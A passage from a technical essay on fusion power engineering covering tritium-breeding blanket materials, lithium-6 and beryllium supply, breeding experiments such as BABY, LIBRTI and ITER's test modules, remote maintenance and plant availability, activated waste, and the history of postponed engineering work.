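where σ is the metal's electrical conductivity, v its speed and B the field strength. The factor k depends on how well the channel walls conduct. Helios would pump its lithium-lead at 6.6 cm per second. In a field of 6 tesla, perfectly conducting walls would cause a pressure drop of nearly 2 megapascals per metre. Steel walls 2 mm thick around a channel 20 cm wide would reduce it to about 0.05. Water cooling keeps the drag low because the alloy only has to move fast enough to deliver its tritium. A blanket that uses liquid metal as its main coolant needs a faster flow and, probably, insulated walls.

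**Liquid lithium.** Pure lithium breeds tritium well even without a separate neutron multiplier, partly because it contains so many lithium-7 nuclei for fast neutrons to hit. It holds tritium strongly, so the tritium pressure is low and little leaks through the walls. This also makes the tritium hard to extract, which is why STEP's start-up inventory could be so large. Liquid lithium reacts violently with water and burns in air, so the blanket needs a coolant other than water and a reliable barrier against leaks. If the lithium itself is the coolant, it has to flow quickly, and magnetic drag becomes a major design problem.

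**Molten fluoride salt.** ARC uses a tank of FLiBe, a salt made of two parts lithium fluoride to one part beryllium fluoride. The beryllium in the salt serves as the neutron multiplier. FLiBe conducts electricity poorly compared with liquid metal, so magnetic drag is small.

The chemistry is more troublesome. When a neutron splits the lithium in lithium fluoride, the leftover fluorine can combine with the tritium to form tritium fluoride (TF), which corrodes metal. Adding beryllium metal ties up the fluorine and favours molecular tritium. This protects the walls from corrosion, but molecular tritium permeates them more easily. Operators can also bubble hydrogen through the salt:

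TF + H₂ ⇌ HT + HF

The gas then carries away the HT, a molecule with one hydrogen and one tritium atom. The reaction also makes hydrogen fluoride (HF), which is corrosive too.

Engineers still lack good data on how tritium moves through FLiBe. Lunn, Orr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tritium speciation and transport in molten FLiBe* that results depend on the salt's impurities, its container and how much free fluorine it holds, so measurements from different laboratories are hard to compare. They also found that, in one earlier paper's permeation measurements, the published formula gives a tritium flow at 700 °C about 16 times smaller than the graph does. The cause is unclear, and a designer who relied on the formula could badly underestimate the leak.

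### Lithium-6 and beryllium

A plant producing a gigawatt of heat uses only about 100 kg of lithium-6 a year, but its blanket must hold far more than the plant burns. Ward and colleagues estimate 50 tonnes for a demonstration plant's blanket and 100 tonnes per gigawatt when a spare blanket is included. Most designs require lithium enriched to 60–90% lithium-6, although pebble blankets might need only 30%.

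Industry has produced lithium-6 on this scale only for nuclear weapons. Between 1953 and 1963, a plant at Oak Ridge made lithium hydroxide containing about 100 tonnes of it, enough to supply one power plant. The process worked because lithium-6 binds to mercury more readily than lithium-7 does. It used 11,000 tonnes of mercury, and about a tenth of that escaped. The United States later banned the method.

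Ward and colleagues calculate that enriching lithium for one plant over ten years would tie up 3,000 to 10,000 tonnes of mercury. They put world mercury production at 2,000 tonnes a year, though another comparison in their paper implies only about 400. The mercury can be reused, but it is hard to see how the process could supply hundreds of plants at either level of production.

The high cost comes from buying so much lithium before the plant earns anything. Lithium-6 sells in small quantities for about $50,000 per kilogram, so 100 tonnes would cost $5 billion at that price. Even at $5,000 per kilogram, it would cost $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion that Ward and colleagues assume for a whole plant of this size. Interest at 7% on that $500 million would be $35 million a year, 70 times the value of the lithium consumed.

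Researchers have proposed separating the isotopes with lasers, ring-shaped molecules called crown ethers, or algae, but nobody has publicly demonstrated any of these methods at scale. The UKAEA has funded six companies to develop enrichment methods. A cleaner version of the mercury process may be the safest choice for a first plant. Its proponents planned to start enrichment by 2040 and finish supplying a DEMO blanket by 2045. That is too late for companies that want to sell electricity in the 2030s.

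Using natural lithium would avoid enrichment and the export controls that apply because of lithium-6's use in weapons. However, in one pebble-bed design, enrichment to 60% raised the TBR by about 25%. Without that gain, the TBR of the blanket in the budget above would fall from 1.13 to 0.90. Natural lithium looks more promising for machines with a very thin first wall, or none, but such machines are still unproven.

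Beryllium is also scarce, and the world produces only a few hundred tonnes a year. It makes up 9% of FLiBe by weight, so every 100 cubic metres of the salt contains roughly 18 tonnes of beryllium. Beryllium dust is toxic, and the metal often contains traces of uranium, which would fission in a blanket and leave radioactive products. Lead is cheap and plentiful, which gives lithium-lead an advantage if many countries build plants at once.

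### What experiments have measured

Researchers in Italy and Japan have long used small neutron generators to test blanket mock-ups. BABY, a recent experiment at MIT, does this with molten salt and also tracks how the tritium comes out of the salt. The first version held 100 millilitres. *Advancing Tritium Self-Sufficiency in Fusion Power Plants* (2024) explains that the team replaced FLiBe with a mixture of lithium fluoride and lithium chloride to avoid handling beryllium while it learned to run the experiment.

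*BABY 1L* (Delaporte-Mathurin, Goles and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version with 1.88 kg of this salt, about a litre, in a nickel-alloy crucible. A generator under the bench fires deuterium into a target containing tritium to produce 14 MeV neutrons. Gas carries the tritium from the salt and from the space around the crucible into vials of water, and the team measures it by counting radioactive decays. The team uses metal foils near the generator to measure how many neutrons it emitted.

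Over four runs, the experiment made about 98 billion tritium atoms from 40 trillion neutrons. The TBR was only 0.00246, mainly because most neutrons missed the small crucible. The important result is that this was 18% higher than the 0.00208 predicted by simulation. In the earlier 100-millilitre version, the measured ratio was 23% lower than predicted.

The newer agreement, which Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues call very good, is good for an early experiment but too loose to show whether a plant would reach a TBR of 1.05 or 1.15. Most of the uncertainty comes from counting neutrons. Results from single runs varied even more, from 0.00215 to 0.00403, and the highest probably included tritium left on surfaces by an earlier run. The salt also contained no beryllium, so BABY has not yet tested neutron multiplication in FLiBe.

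With pure helium, the tritium took 30 to 60 days to come out. Bubbling the helium through the salt made little difference, but adding 0.1% hydrogen from the start cut the time to four days. At least 96% of the tritium came out as HT or T₂ with or without hydrogen, so a change in chemical form can't explain the faster release. The team suspects that hydrogen displaces tritium stuck to metal surfaces. If so, much of a plant's tritium could stay on its pipe walls unless the design accounts for this effect.

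MIT's next experiment, LIBRA, would use about 1,000 kg of FLiBe. That should be enough to surround much of the neutron source and test neutron multiplication and tritium breeding together. In November 2026, Lunn and colleagues still listed it as planned.

Britain's £220 million Lithium Breeding Tritium Innovation programme, LIBRTI, is building a larger test facility at Culham, near Oxford, and has bought a 14 MeV neutron source from SHINE. In July 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems became its first international partner and agreed to build the first test pieces, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026). The company hopes to show net tritium production, meaning more tritium atoms out than neutrons in. This would be a major advance over BABY, but a source as strong as SHINE's FLARE system would make only about 20 micrograms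 of tritium a day at a TBR of 1.

### ITER's test blankets

ITER will place four test blankets in two openings in its wall. Europe is supplying two of them. One uses lithium-lead and water, and the other, which Europe is developing with Korea, uses ceramic pebbles and helium. Japan is supplying a pebble blanket cooled by water, and China is supplying one cooled by helium. Each blanket will have its own cooling and tritium extraction systems, so it will be a small working model of a power plant's blanket.

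Giancarli (2025), in *The ITER TBM Program*, expects each test blanket module to make at most 15 to 25 milligrams of tritium a day. A DEMO plant with 2 gigawatts of fusion power would have to make about 350 grams a day, at least 14,000 times as much.

ITER's short plasma pulses limit what it can test. A module takes 80 to 100 seconds to respond to a change in heat, but tritium takes a few thousand seconds to move through the extraction system. A 300-second pulse is therefore long enough for temperatures to settle but too short for tritium levels to do so. Operators plan to run about 32 pulses over 16 hours on some days, so that tritium production, extraction and leakage approach a steady pattern. In the early campaigns, when there are few neutrons, electric heaters will supply the missing heat.

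The steel will also receive a low neutron dose, about 0.035 dpa over the first five campaigns, which a power plant's wall could reach in less than a day. The tests can check breeding calculations and tritium extraction, but they can't show whether an aged blanket would still contain its tritium.

The modules are still at the design stage. Fusion for Energy's *ITER Test Blanket Modules move forward* reports that teams have held the preliminary design review meetings for both European modules and hope to close the reviews by the end of the year. Fusion for Energy had scheduled the reviews for 2026. ITER had six of its vacuum vessel's nine sections in place by July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). But research operation will start only in 2035, using deuterium alone, and tritium will come later.

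| Project | Tritium production | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BABY, 1 litre | Half a trillionth of a gram over four runs | First results published |
| LIBRTI | About 20 micrograms a day, if its source matches FLARE | Facility under construction |
| One ITER module | 15 to 25 milligrams a day | European designs under review |
| 2-gigawatt DEMO | About 350 g a day | Design studies |

BABY has bred and extracted only traces of tritium. LIBRTI may show that a blanket section can make more tritium atoms than the number of neutrons it receives, and ITER should test extraction next to a real plasma. None of the three is designed to keep a plasma running on tritium from its own blanket. The first attempt at that will probably be in a pilot power plant.

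If ARC keeps to its schedule, it would reach that point first, years before ITER's modules are first exposed to a tritium plasma. ARC's designers will have to rely on LIBRTI, laboratory work with salt, and simulations. STEP is still looking for a company to lead its blanket work. World Nuclear News' *Bids invited for construction of UK prototype fusion plant* (2026) reports that the £20 million contract for this work should begin in April 2027.

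## Can a radioactive machine be repaired fast enough?

Neutron damage will force a power plant to replace its blanket every few years, and a leak could stop the plant at any time. If remote machinery needs months for each repair, the plant may be shut down much of the time.

### Activation and decay heat

Neutrons make ordinary metals radioactive, a process called activation. For example, a fast neutron can knock a proton out of iron-54, which makes up about 6% of natural iron:

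n + ⁵⁴Fe → ⁵⁴Mn + p

Manganese-54 has a half-life of 312 days and emits penetrating gamma rays. Tantalum, which metallurgists add to reduced-activation steel, captures neutrons and becomes tantalum-182, with a half-life of 115 days. Both isotopes are practically gone after a century, but they make the steel intensely radioactive in the months when it needs handling.

Crofts, Loving and colleagues estimate in *EU DEMO Remote Maintenance System development during the Pre-Concept Design Phase* that the dose rate near the centre of DEMO could approach 2,000 sieverts per hour at the start of maintenance, about a month after the plasma stops. They give a maximum of about 500 sieverts per hour for ITER. A sudden dose of around 5 sieverts is often fatal, and at 2,000 sieverts per hour a person would receive it in nine seconds. Waiting doesn't help much, because after a year the dose rate would still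 be about a third of what it was after a week.

The same radioactive decays heat the metal. Operators can keep coolant flowing through the blanket during most of the shutdown, but they have to disconnect the coolant before lifting a piece out. Crofts and colleagues expect the piece to exceed 200 °C.

Radiation also destroys robots. Cameras degrade quickly, and a dexterous manipulator built from existing parts would last less than six weeks at DEMO's peak dose rate. DEMO's designers therefore want their machinery to work mainly from the ports, the openings in the vessel. The dose rate there is only about 1 sievert per hour while the blanket is in place, though it rises sharply when a radioactive component passes through.

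Radiation is a problem even outside the vacuum vessel. *Shutdown dose rates in-cryostat outside the EU-DEMO vacuum vessel* reports more than 1,000 microsieverts per hour there 12 days after shutdown. A worker would reach 20 millisieverts, a common annual limit, in less than 20 hours. Extra shielding in the vessel could reduce the rate to below 100 microsieverts per hour.

### Remote handling at JET and ITER

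JET, which closed in 2023, provided the best evidence so far that remote handling works in a tokamak. In 1998, after experiments with tritium, operators replaced its divertor modules using a two-armed manipulator on a long jointed boom. They worked the arms from a control room, watching through cameras and feeling the forces through the controls. They later installed much of a new metal wall in a similar way. But JET was an experiment, so its owners could shut it for many months.

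Automation could make repairs faster. In trials at UKAEA, one robot undid the screws on wall tiles while another swapped the tiles. Crofts and colleagues report that this was much quicker than the same work by human operators at JET. The robots completed 18 of 20 replacements. When they also had to inspect the wall and decide which tiles to replace, they completed only three of five attempts, although each separate task was reliable. The trials took place without radiation.

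ITER's machinery must be able to replace 440 first-wall panels in a two-year maintenance period, according to Maruyama, Noguchi and colleagues (2015), in *Availability Analysis of the ITER Blanket Remote Handling System*. Working day and night, it would have about 40 hours per panel. Two years is acceptable for an experiment, but too long for a power plant to shut down every few years.

### Replacing DEMO's blanket

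DEMO's designers have divided the blanket into 80 segments, each about 12 metres tall. Smaller segments would be easier to lift, but there would be more of them, and vehicles would have to collect them from inside the vessel. *Conceptual study of the remote maintenance of the DEMO breeding blanket* (Bachmann, Gliss and colleagues, 2022) and *Replacement strategy of the EU-DEMO and CFETR breeding blanket pipes* (Mozzillo, Bachmann and colleagues, 2024) describe a replacement that would go roughly as follows.

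1. Operators stop the plasma and let the most short-lived radioactivity fade for about a month, while coolant carries away the decay heat.
2. A sealed container called a cask docks with a port at the top of the vessel. A double door between them keeps radioactive dust and tritium from escaping, and machinery removes the port's cover.
3. Cutting tools travel down inside the pipes and sever them just above the blanket, while others cut the upper ends from outside. A transporter then lifts out all 20 of the port's pipes in one 6-tonne bundle.
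4. Machinery removes the shielding in the port and any divertor parts in the way. It then tilts each segment off its supports, swings it clear of its neighbours and pulls it up into a cask, which takes it to another building.
5. New segments come in by the same route. Machinery lowers the pipes back into place, pushes their ends into line and welds them.
6. Other tools check the welds for leaks. Once the port is shut, operators pump the air out of the vessel and prepare it for plasma.

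Bachmann and colleagues assume that crews would work at about four ports at once to finish within a few months. If the work took four months, the crew at each port would have about six days per segment for removal and installation combined.

The pipes take the longest. DEMO has 320 of them, so cutting both ends of each would mean 640 cuts and 640 new welds. Leaving the pipes in place at 12 of the 16 ports would reduce each number to 400, but a vehicle inside the vessel would then have to carry segments to the other four ports. The welds must also be extremely reliable, because even a one in a thousand chance of each weld leaking would mean a 47% chance of at least one leak among 640. Some of the steel will have spent years near the plasma, and the helium inside it can spoil a weld.

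Crofts and colleagues tested lasers to speed up the work. Their tool cut a pipe with a 5 mm wall in 34 seconds and welded one with a 3 mm wall in 25 seconds, about five times faster than conventional welding. But the welds did not fully meet the relevant standards, and DEMO's larger pipes have walls 16 mm thick. Mechanical connectors would be quicker still, but no seal has yet been qualified for a helium pipe at 550 °C and almost 100 times atmospheric pressure. The permitted leak is so small that one cubic centimetre of gas at atmospheric pressure would take about 30 years to escape.

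Lifting the segments is the other main difficulty. According to Crofts and colleagues, a segment weighs up to 80 tonnes, compared with 4.5 tonnes for an ITER blanket module. Gaps between segments are only 20 mm, but neutrons could distort a segment by as much as 100 mm. Most segments also hang to one side of the port, so they twist the machine that lifts them. One proposed mast would have bent enough to move the bottom of a segment by 350 mm. The team's preferred lifting machine was stiffer but not strong enough for the earthquake that designers had to consider. When this design phase ended in 2020, an outside panel concluded that nobody had found a viable way to replace the segments remotely.

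Bachmann and colleagues have since designed a stronger lifting machine. Calculations suggest it could carry 126 tonnes, only 70% of the weight of the heaviest segment if the lithium-lead stays inside. Wedge-shaped supports would guide each segment over the last few centimetres, so the machine would have to position it only to within 40 mm instead of 5 mm. The team has not yet worked out how long a full replacement would take, and the design still needs a test facility.

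### From repair time to availability

Availability depends on how often a machine fails and how long each repair takes. Engineers calculate it as

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair.

Suppose a blanket has 100 modules and each fails on average once in 50 years of running. A module will then fail every six months on average. If a repair takes two months, the plant runs for six months out of every eight, and its availability cannot exceed 75%. With a four-month repair, the limit is 60%. To reach 90% with two-month repairs, the plant would have to run for 18 months between failures, so each module would have to last 150 years on average.

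Many industrial plants avoid shutdowns by installing a spare pump or valve and switching to it when the first one fails. The blanket has no room for spares, so a single leak shuts down the plant.

Planned replacements take up more time. With several kinds of stoppage, the formula becomes

availability = 1 / (1 + r₁/t₁ + r₂/t₂ + …)

where each r is the length of one kind of stoppage and each t is the running time between stoppages of that kind. Take the plant with two-month repairs and suppose that replacing the whole blanket takes six months. At 24 dpa per year of continuous running, a wall that lasts 50 dpa needs replacing after 25 months, and availability falls to 64%. If the wall lasts only 20 dpa, replacement comes after 10 months and availability is 52%. That is barely above the 50% that a plant needs to be reasonably confident of fuelling itself, according to *Physics and technology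 considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle*.

### How often will a blanket fail?

Nobody has run a breeding blanket in a fusion plant, so there are no failure records. An international study by Abdou, Berk and colleagues (1996) worked backwards from the goal of 50% availability for DEMO. Other parts of the plant fail too, so the blanket alone would need about 80% availability. If recovery from a failure took three months, the blanket would have to run for more than a year between failures. Each of its 80 modules would then have to last 80 years on average before failing.

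A later target looks much easier to meet, but it depends on fast repairs. In *Scientific Framework for Advancing Blanket/FW/Tritium Fuel Cycle Systems towards FNSF & DEMO*, Abdou, Ying and colleagues (2014) ask for about 11 years between failures for each of 100 modules, which means a failure somewhere in the blanket every six weeks. They assume that 95% of failures take 100 hours to fix and the rest take 800. It is hard to see how crews could cool the machine, dock a cask, cut pipes and reweld them in 100 hours. If every failure took two months to repair, the blanket's availability would fall from 88% to 41%.

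| Case | Modules | Years between failures, per module | Average repair | Blanket availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 100 | 50 | 2 months | 75% |
| Abdou and colleagues, 1996 target | 80 | 80 | 3 months | 80% |
| Abdou and colleagues, 2014 target | 100 | 11 | 135 hours | 88% |
| 2014 failure rate with slower repairs | 100 | 11 | 2 months | 41% |

Extrapolating from other technologies, Abdou and colleagues also expected in their 2014 work that a blanket built with present knowledge would fail after hours or days and take months to repair. An early test facility would then be available only a few percent of the time. They concluded that research should put reliability ahead of a long neutron lifetime, since a blanket that leaks in its first month never reaches 50 dpa. Their 2015 review, *Blanket/first wall challenges and required R&D on the pathway to DEMO*, calls the blanket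 and first wall one of the principal remaining challenges in national fusion road maps.

Commercial Fusion's *Predicting fusion blanket lifetimes* gives a more recent and more optimistic model prediction of 21.7 years between failures for the first wall of a planned Chinese reactor, about twice the 11-year target. If the figure applies to one module, as the target does, a wall of 100 modules would still have a failure about every 11 weeks. The model accounts for repeated heating and cooling as the plasma switches on and off. Engineers can update it with new data, but they have no operating record to use.

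Supporting equipment may have higher availability. Dongiovanni, of the Italian research agency ENEA, estimated that the cooling and tritium systems for two types of ITER test blanket would be available 89 to 99% of the time. The estimate doesn't cover the blankets, and much of the supporting equipment is outside the vessel, where repairs are easier.

Records from existing tokamaks offer some encouragement. Maisonnier reports in *RAMI* that they were available for an average of 75% of their planned operating time. But campaigns filled only about 30% of the calendar, with 10 to 14 hours of operation a day, so the machines were available for only about 9 to 13% of all hours. Most of the delays at JET came from power supplies, control systems and plasma heating. None of these machines had a breeding blanket, and the only one in the survey with an actively cooled wall had below-average availability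 because of leaks.

Maisonnier also doubts that engineers can predict reliability accurately in advance. Small changes in design or manufacture can greatly alter failure rates, and accurate figures may come only after years of service. New machines tend to fail most often at the start, so the first plant is likely to have more breakdowns than its successors. He recommends a programme of testing, repair and redesign to raise reliability step by step. The conference abstract *Reliability Gets Hot at 100 Million Degrees* (2026) says the problem still gets little attention, and calls the lack of good methods for assessing reliability and maintenance a critical gap in the industry.

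### Designs that are easier to take apart

Much of DEMO's maintenance trouble comes from its magnets, whose coils form a cage around the vessel and leave only narrow openings. ARC's original design avoids this with coils that come apart. Crews would drain the molten salt, lift off the top halves of the coils and remove the vessel in one piece. Engineers could weld and test a complete new vessel before bringing it into the radioactive hall.

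Coils that come apart need electrical joints, and the joints are not superconducting. A joint with a resistance of a billionth of an ohm carrying 50,000 amperes would produce

50,000² × 10⁻⁹ = 2.5 watts

of heat. Removing this at 20 degrees above absolute zero would take about 125 watts of electricity, which is tolerable even for thousands of joints. But dirt or a poor fit could raise the resistance a hundredfold, and the heat with it. Machinery would have to remake every joint cleanly after each replacement, and the joints must also withstand the enormous forces on the coils. Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, had copper coils with sliding joints, but nobody has yet run a tokamak with superconducting coils that come apart.

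Replacing the whole vessel could shorten ARC's planned replacements, but the plant could still lose a great deal of time to small failures such as leaks. If one cooling channel leaked and crews couldn't reach it, they might have to warm the magnets, open them and take out the entire vessel. The plant would need a spare vessel ready and somewhere to keep the old one cool.

Joints could help more when a magnet itself fails. Abdou and colleagues estimated in 2014 that repairing a major failure in one of the main coils would take 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. Joints could let crews replace a coil much faster, without first dismantling most of the machine. STEP's designers also want joints in the main coils, partly so that machinery can reach the inner components more easily.

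Another approach uses larger magnets with wider gaps, so crews can pull out whole sectors of the machine. Replacing several sectors at once saves time because the plant cools down and opens only once. But larger magnets cost more, and the owner has to buy more spare sectors. DEMO's designers are considering smaller changes, such as handling segments from above and below at the same time or replacing only the armour that faces the plasma.

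### Tritiated and activated waste

Based on figures from Crofts and colleagues, a full set of DEMO segments could weigh about 5,800 tonnes, and every replacement would turn one set into radioactive waste. The waste would contain tritium that has soaked into the material and isotopes that neutrons have made from the metal.

Britain classes waste as low-level if its beta and gamma activity is below 12 billion decays per second per tonne. About 34 micrograms of tritium would push a tonne of clean metal over that limit and into the intermediate-level category. Removing tritium can therefore save money, because low-level waste is up to ten times cheaper to dispose of, according to World Nuclear News' *Detritiation facility reopens at Culham* (2026). In August 2026, UKAEA reopened a furnace at Culham to remove tritium from JET parts. Gas carries the released tritium to a catalyst, which converts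 it to water that operators can collect. Trials showed that the furnace could treat components without taking them apart and could process different materials together.

DEMO's plans include a much larger oven that would heat used blankets to between 800 and 1,000 °C. For STEP, researchers are also studying acids that dissolve the surface layer, where most of the tritium usually is. A plant could reuse any tritium it recovers as fuel.

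Heating doesn't remove the radioactive isotopes that neutrons create in the metal. JET's parts received few neutrons compared with a power plant's, so removing tritium can be enough to make them low-level waste. Steel from a power plant's first wall would remain intermediate-level waste for decades. In *Developing Power Plant Materials Using the Life Cycle Lens*, Quadling, Bowden and colleagues calculate that less than 20% of STEP's waste, excluding coolants, would still be intermediate-level after 100 years. Some would still be intermediate-level after 1,000 years, partly because of carbon-14 and niobium-94. Carbon-14 forms from nitrogen in the steel and has a half-life of 5,730 years. Niobium-94 forms from traces of niobium that steelmakers find hard to remove.

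## Were these problems hidden, or known and postponed?

Specialists knew about most of fusion's downstream problems decades ago. Researchers had described a tritium-breeding blanket by 1954, and by 1973 they had also written about neutron damage, radioactive structures and the need to keep replacing the first wall. Critics later publicized these problems. But many early figures were far too optimistic, and researchers did not anticipate some kinds of damage.

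### The early record

Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astronomer, devised the stellarator in 1951 and soon assembled a team of engineers to study a full-scale power plant. The only stellarator running at the time was a table-top machine with a glass tube 5 cm across. Stix (1998), in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*, explains that the team assumed confinement and heating would be adequate. The team's 281-page study, dated August 1954, covered a lithium blanket 60 cm thick, the plant's tritium inventory, heat removal and mechanical stresses.

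Three years later, Johnson (1957), in *Appraisal of Possible Stellarator Blanket Systems*, compared materials for the blanket. He saw that pumping liquid lithium out through the magnetic field would take too much energy unless engineers could insulate the tubes. He also discussed corrosion, leaks between lithium and water, and the use of beryllium to make more tritium. His favourite blanket, which none of today's main designs uses, was molten lithium nitrite with water to slow the neutrons. He expected to recover over 99.9% of the tritium with a plant costing less than $1.2 million.

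But confinement was going badly. Princeton's B-3 stellarator, which started in 1958, never held its plasma for more than a few tens of microseconds. In *Recent developments in controlled fusion* (1964), Bishop called "adequate and stable confinement" the field's most critical problem.

Fusion engineering got more attention after a conference at Culham in 1969. Before that, only a few isolated papers on reactor technology had appeared, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Proceedings of the International Working Sessions on Fusion Reactor Technology* (1971). About 150 people attended the Oak Ridge meeting. Don Steiner, who organised the meeting, said the field was in its infancy, with many paper studies and very little experimental work. People often asked him whether it was premature to take the subject seriously.

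A group at the University of Wisconsin then designed a complete plant, partly to uncover technological problems. *UWMAK-I* (Badger, Abdou and colleagues, 1973) describes a 5,000-megawatt tokamak made of stainless steel and cooled by liquid lithium. The group expected neutrons to make the first wall brittle and planned to replace it every two years. With a neutron load of 1.25 megawatts per square metre and 80% availability, the wall would receive 2 megawatt-years per square metre in that time. By Kemp's conversion for steel, this is about 24 dpa, close to the 20 dpa after which Europe plans to replace DEMO's first blanket.

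The best-known public criticism came in 1983, when Lawrence Lidsky, an MIT nuclear engineer who had worked on fusion for about twenty years, published "The Trouble with Fusion" in the magazine *Technology Review*. *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999) quotes the article at length to rebut it. Lidsky accepted that burning deuterium and tritium might succeed as science. But he argued that the neutrons would damage the reactor and make it radioactive, and that any such plant would be large, complex, expensive and unreliable. "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it," he wrote. He wanted more research on fuels that release few neutrons or none.

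Stacey replied that finding materials to withstand the neutrons had been the main aim of fusion materials research for more than two decades. He also pointed to some 1,500 person-years of design work on ITER, which outside reviewers had judged workable. Both men treated the problems as familiar and disagreed about whether engineers could solve them. Stacey had a good case on size, since better plasmas had reduced the radius a reactor would need. His answer on reliability was weaker, because he compared fusion reactors with jet airliners, which became reliable through long experience in service that no fusion plant has had.

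Congress heard from the critics too. Lidsky sat on the advisory panel for *Starpower*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 report on American fusion research. Mohamed Abdou, who helped design UWMAK-I, was an outside reviewer. A decade later, a letter to Physics Today called fusion power stations "hopeless solely because of engineering considerations".

### What only experiments and detailed design revealed

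Radiation damage surprised the specialists. At Oak Ridge in 1971, F. W. Wiffen reported that researchers had made "rather bad mistakes" over the previous ten years by extrapolating beyond their data. They had not predicted that helium would make metals brittle, or that vacancies would gather into voids and make metals swell. Participants in Wiffen's session considered these two of the main problems for a fusion reactor, but they lacked the data to predict how long a first wall would last.

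Researchers also gave some problems more attention than others. Steiner noted that many had studied how neutrons travel through a blanket, where they could draw on two decades of fission experience. Few had considered how to fuel the plasma and recover the unburnt fuel, because they had almost no relevant experience. Yet burn efficiency and processing time later turned out to greatly affect how much tritium a plant needs.

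UWMAK-I shows how much the estimates have changed since the early 1970s:

| | UWMAK-I | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tritium breeding ratio | 1.49 | About 1.15 in typical tokamak studies |
| Time to double the tritium stock | 2 to 3 months | More than 4 years |
| Share of tritium burned | 7.2% | 0.36 to 10%, depending on the method |
| Time to replace a failed section | Less than a week | Perhaps 2 or 3 months |
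| Price of tritium | Nothing | $30,000 per gram |

Some of the gap reflects different plant designs. Liquid lithium, for example, breeds tritium unusually well. The Wisconsin group assumed a zero price because it imagined a mature industry with tritium to spare. This left out the cost of starting the first plants.

The group also assumed that repairs would be quick. Badger and colleagues allowed four weeks a year for replacing the wall and four for everything unplanned. The plasma would burn for 5,400 seconds at a time, with 390-second pauses, so the fraction of maximum output was

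5,400/5,790 × (52 − 8)/52 ≈ 79%.

If replacing one failed section a year took three months instead of one week, the result would fall to about 57%. A one-week replacement looked plausible on a drawing, with spare sections kept nearby. DEMO's designers later had to deal with hundreds of pipe welds, narrow gaps and segments that neutrons might have bent.

Tritium breeding followed a similar course. Abdou, Vold and colleagues (1986) calculated both the ratio a plant would need and the ratio a blanket could achieve, and found that the margin was too small to cover all the uncertainties. They suggested several ways to reduce the required ratio:

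- burn more than 5% of the tritium in the plasma;
- make the tritium processing system more than 99% reliable and fix its failures within a day;
- keep losses from exhaust processing, apart from decay, below about 0.1%.

Uncertain nuclear data mattered less than uncertainty about what the plant would contain. For example, engineers working on ITER's detailed design later found that the first wall might have to be about 7 cm thick, according to Sawan and Abdou. A thicker wall leaves fewer neutrons for breeding, so designers can't know how much tritium a blanket will make until they have worked out the wall's stresses and cooling.

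Some estimates improved. An analyst at Oak Ridge calculated that pumping lithium in and out of a tokamak's magnetic field would take too much power, but two years later the Wisconsin group had found a flow path that needed only 22 megawatts.

### The missing neutron source

By 1971, researchers knew they could not test materials properly without a source of fusion-like neutrons. Harry Dreicer and Dale Henderson of Los Alamos told the Oak Ridge meeting that such tests required a flux of 14 MeV neutrons a thousand times larger than any available. They proposed a source that would fire a one-ampere beam of tritium ions at 300,000 electronvolts into a supersonic jet of deuterium gas. It would have produced 9 parts per million of helium a month in niobium, then the leading material for a hot wall, compared with 30 in a fusion power reactor and 0.008 in a fast fission reactor.

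Dreicer and Henderson believed all the major components could be built with existing technology, and they expected construction to be "relatively straightforward" if people thought the need was great enough. Fifty-five years later, nobody has built a fusion-like source of that strength, and Spain has only just begun the main building of IFMIF-DONES.

They may have been too confident, judging by the slow progress of the IFMIF-DONES prototype accelerator, although its beam has a much higher energy. Even so, the lack of a neutron source can't fully explain the lack of hardware, because governments could have paid for a serious attempt to build a source. Much of the other work needed no fusion neutrons. For example, engineers can practise lifting a dummy 80-tonne segment and test tritium extraction with deuterium.

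### Designing for an unsettled plasma

A better reason for engineers to wait was that nobody knew what kind of machine the technology would serve. Steiner warned in 1971 that unexpected results in plasma physics could change the requirements. Estimates of how much of a reactor's power would heat the first wall ranged from 1% to 31%. After the Culham conference drew attention to radiation damage, designers began to consider reducing the power on the wall from 10 megawatts per square metre to about 1.

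The leading type of machine had also just changed. Spitzer's team had planned a figure-eight stellarator with 20,000 tons of copper coils, but in 1969 Princeton converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak. A blanket built for Spitzer's plant would have been useless in the new machine.

The preferred wall material also changed. In 1971, the leading candidate for a hot wall was niobium, which might have run at 1,000 °C. Within about eighteen months, successive calculations greatly raised estimates of how radioactive it would become. UWMAK-I used stainless steel, and today's designers prefer reduced-activation steels, which must contain almost no niobium. A large programme to qualify niobium would have produced little that a modern plant could use.

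This argument applies to some of the postponed work more than the rest. Every plant that burns deuterium and tritium produces 14 MeV neutrons, whatever the shape of its magnets, and has to recover unburnt tritium. A neutron source and a tritium-processing loop would therefore have been useful for almost any design. Detailed blanket designs and lifting machines were much more likely to become obsolete.

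### Where the money went

American spending on magnetic fusion rose more than tenfold during the 1970s, when the public worried about energy supplies and the environment. By 1987, it had fallen to about half its peak, adjusted for inflation. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the fall to budget deficits and a reduced sense of urgency. Funding fell even though, by the Office's account, the programme had made substantial technical progress.

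They may still have influenced how researchers divided the money. The office expected current and planned experiments to settle most of the remaining scientific questions over the next few years. It thought engineers could probably then complete the work needed for a reactor, if the results held no major surprises. But the programme could not afford to finish and operate some of its existing facilities, so a costly new source for testing materials would have had to compete with them for money. The overall totals do not show whether materials and fuel technology lost more than plasma physics.

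Large plasma machines could also crowd out other work. In 1997, Hirsch, Kulcinski (who had directed the UWMAK-I study) and Shanny warned in *Fusion Research with a Future*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that ITER would take so much of the American fusion budget that other concepts would go largely unexplored for at least a decade. But ITER did pay for engineering. By 1999, about $800 million of research had supported its design, covering all its major components.

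Governments are now paying for some of the postponed work, including Britain's tritium-breeding programme and IFMIF-DONES. But individual project budgets do not show what share of each country's fusion spending goes to materials and fuel.

### Was it right to wait?

A blanket has no value if the plasma never works. Suppose that a technology programme costs C, and that plasma research has a probability p of succeeding. Starting early wastes C if plasma research fails, while starting late causes some loss L if it succeeds. Starting early is then the better choice if

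p L > (1 − p) C.

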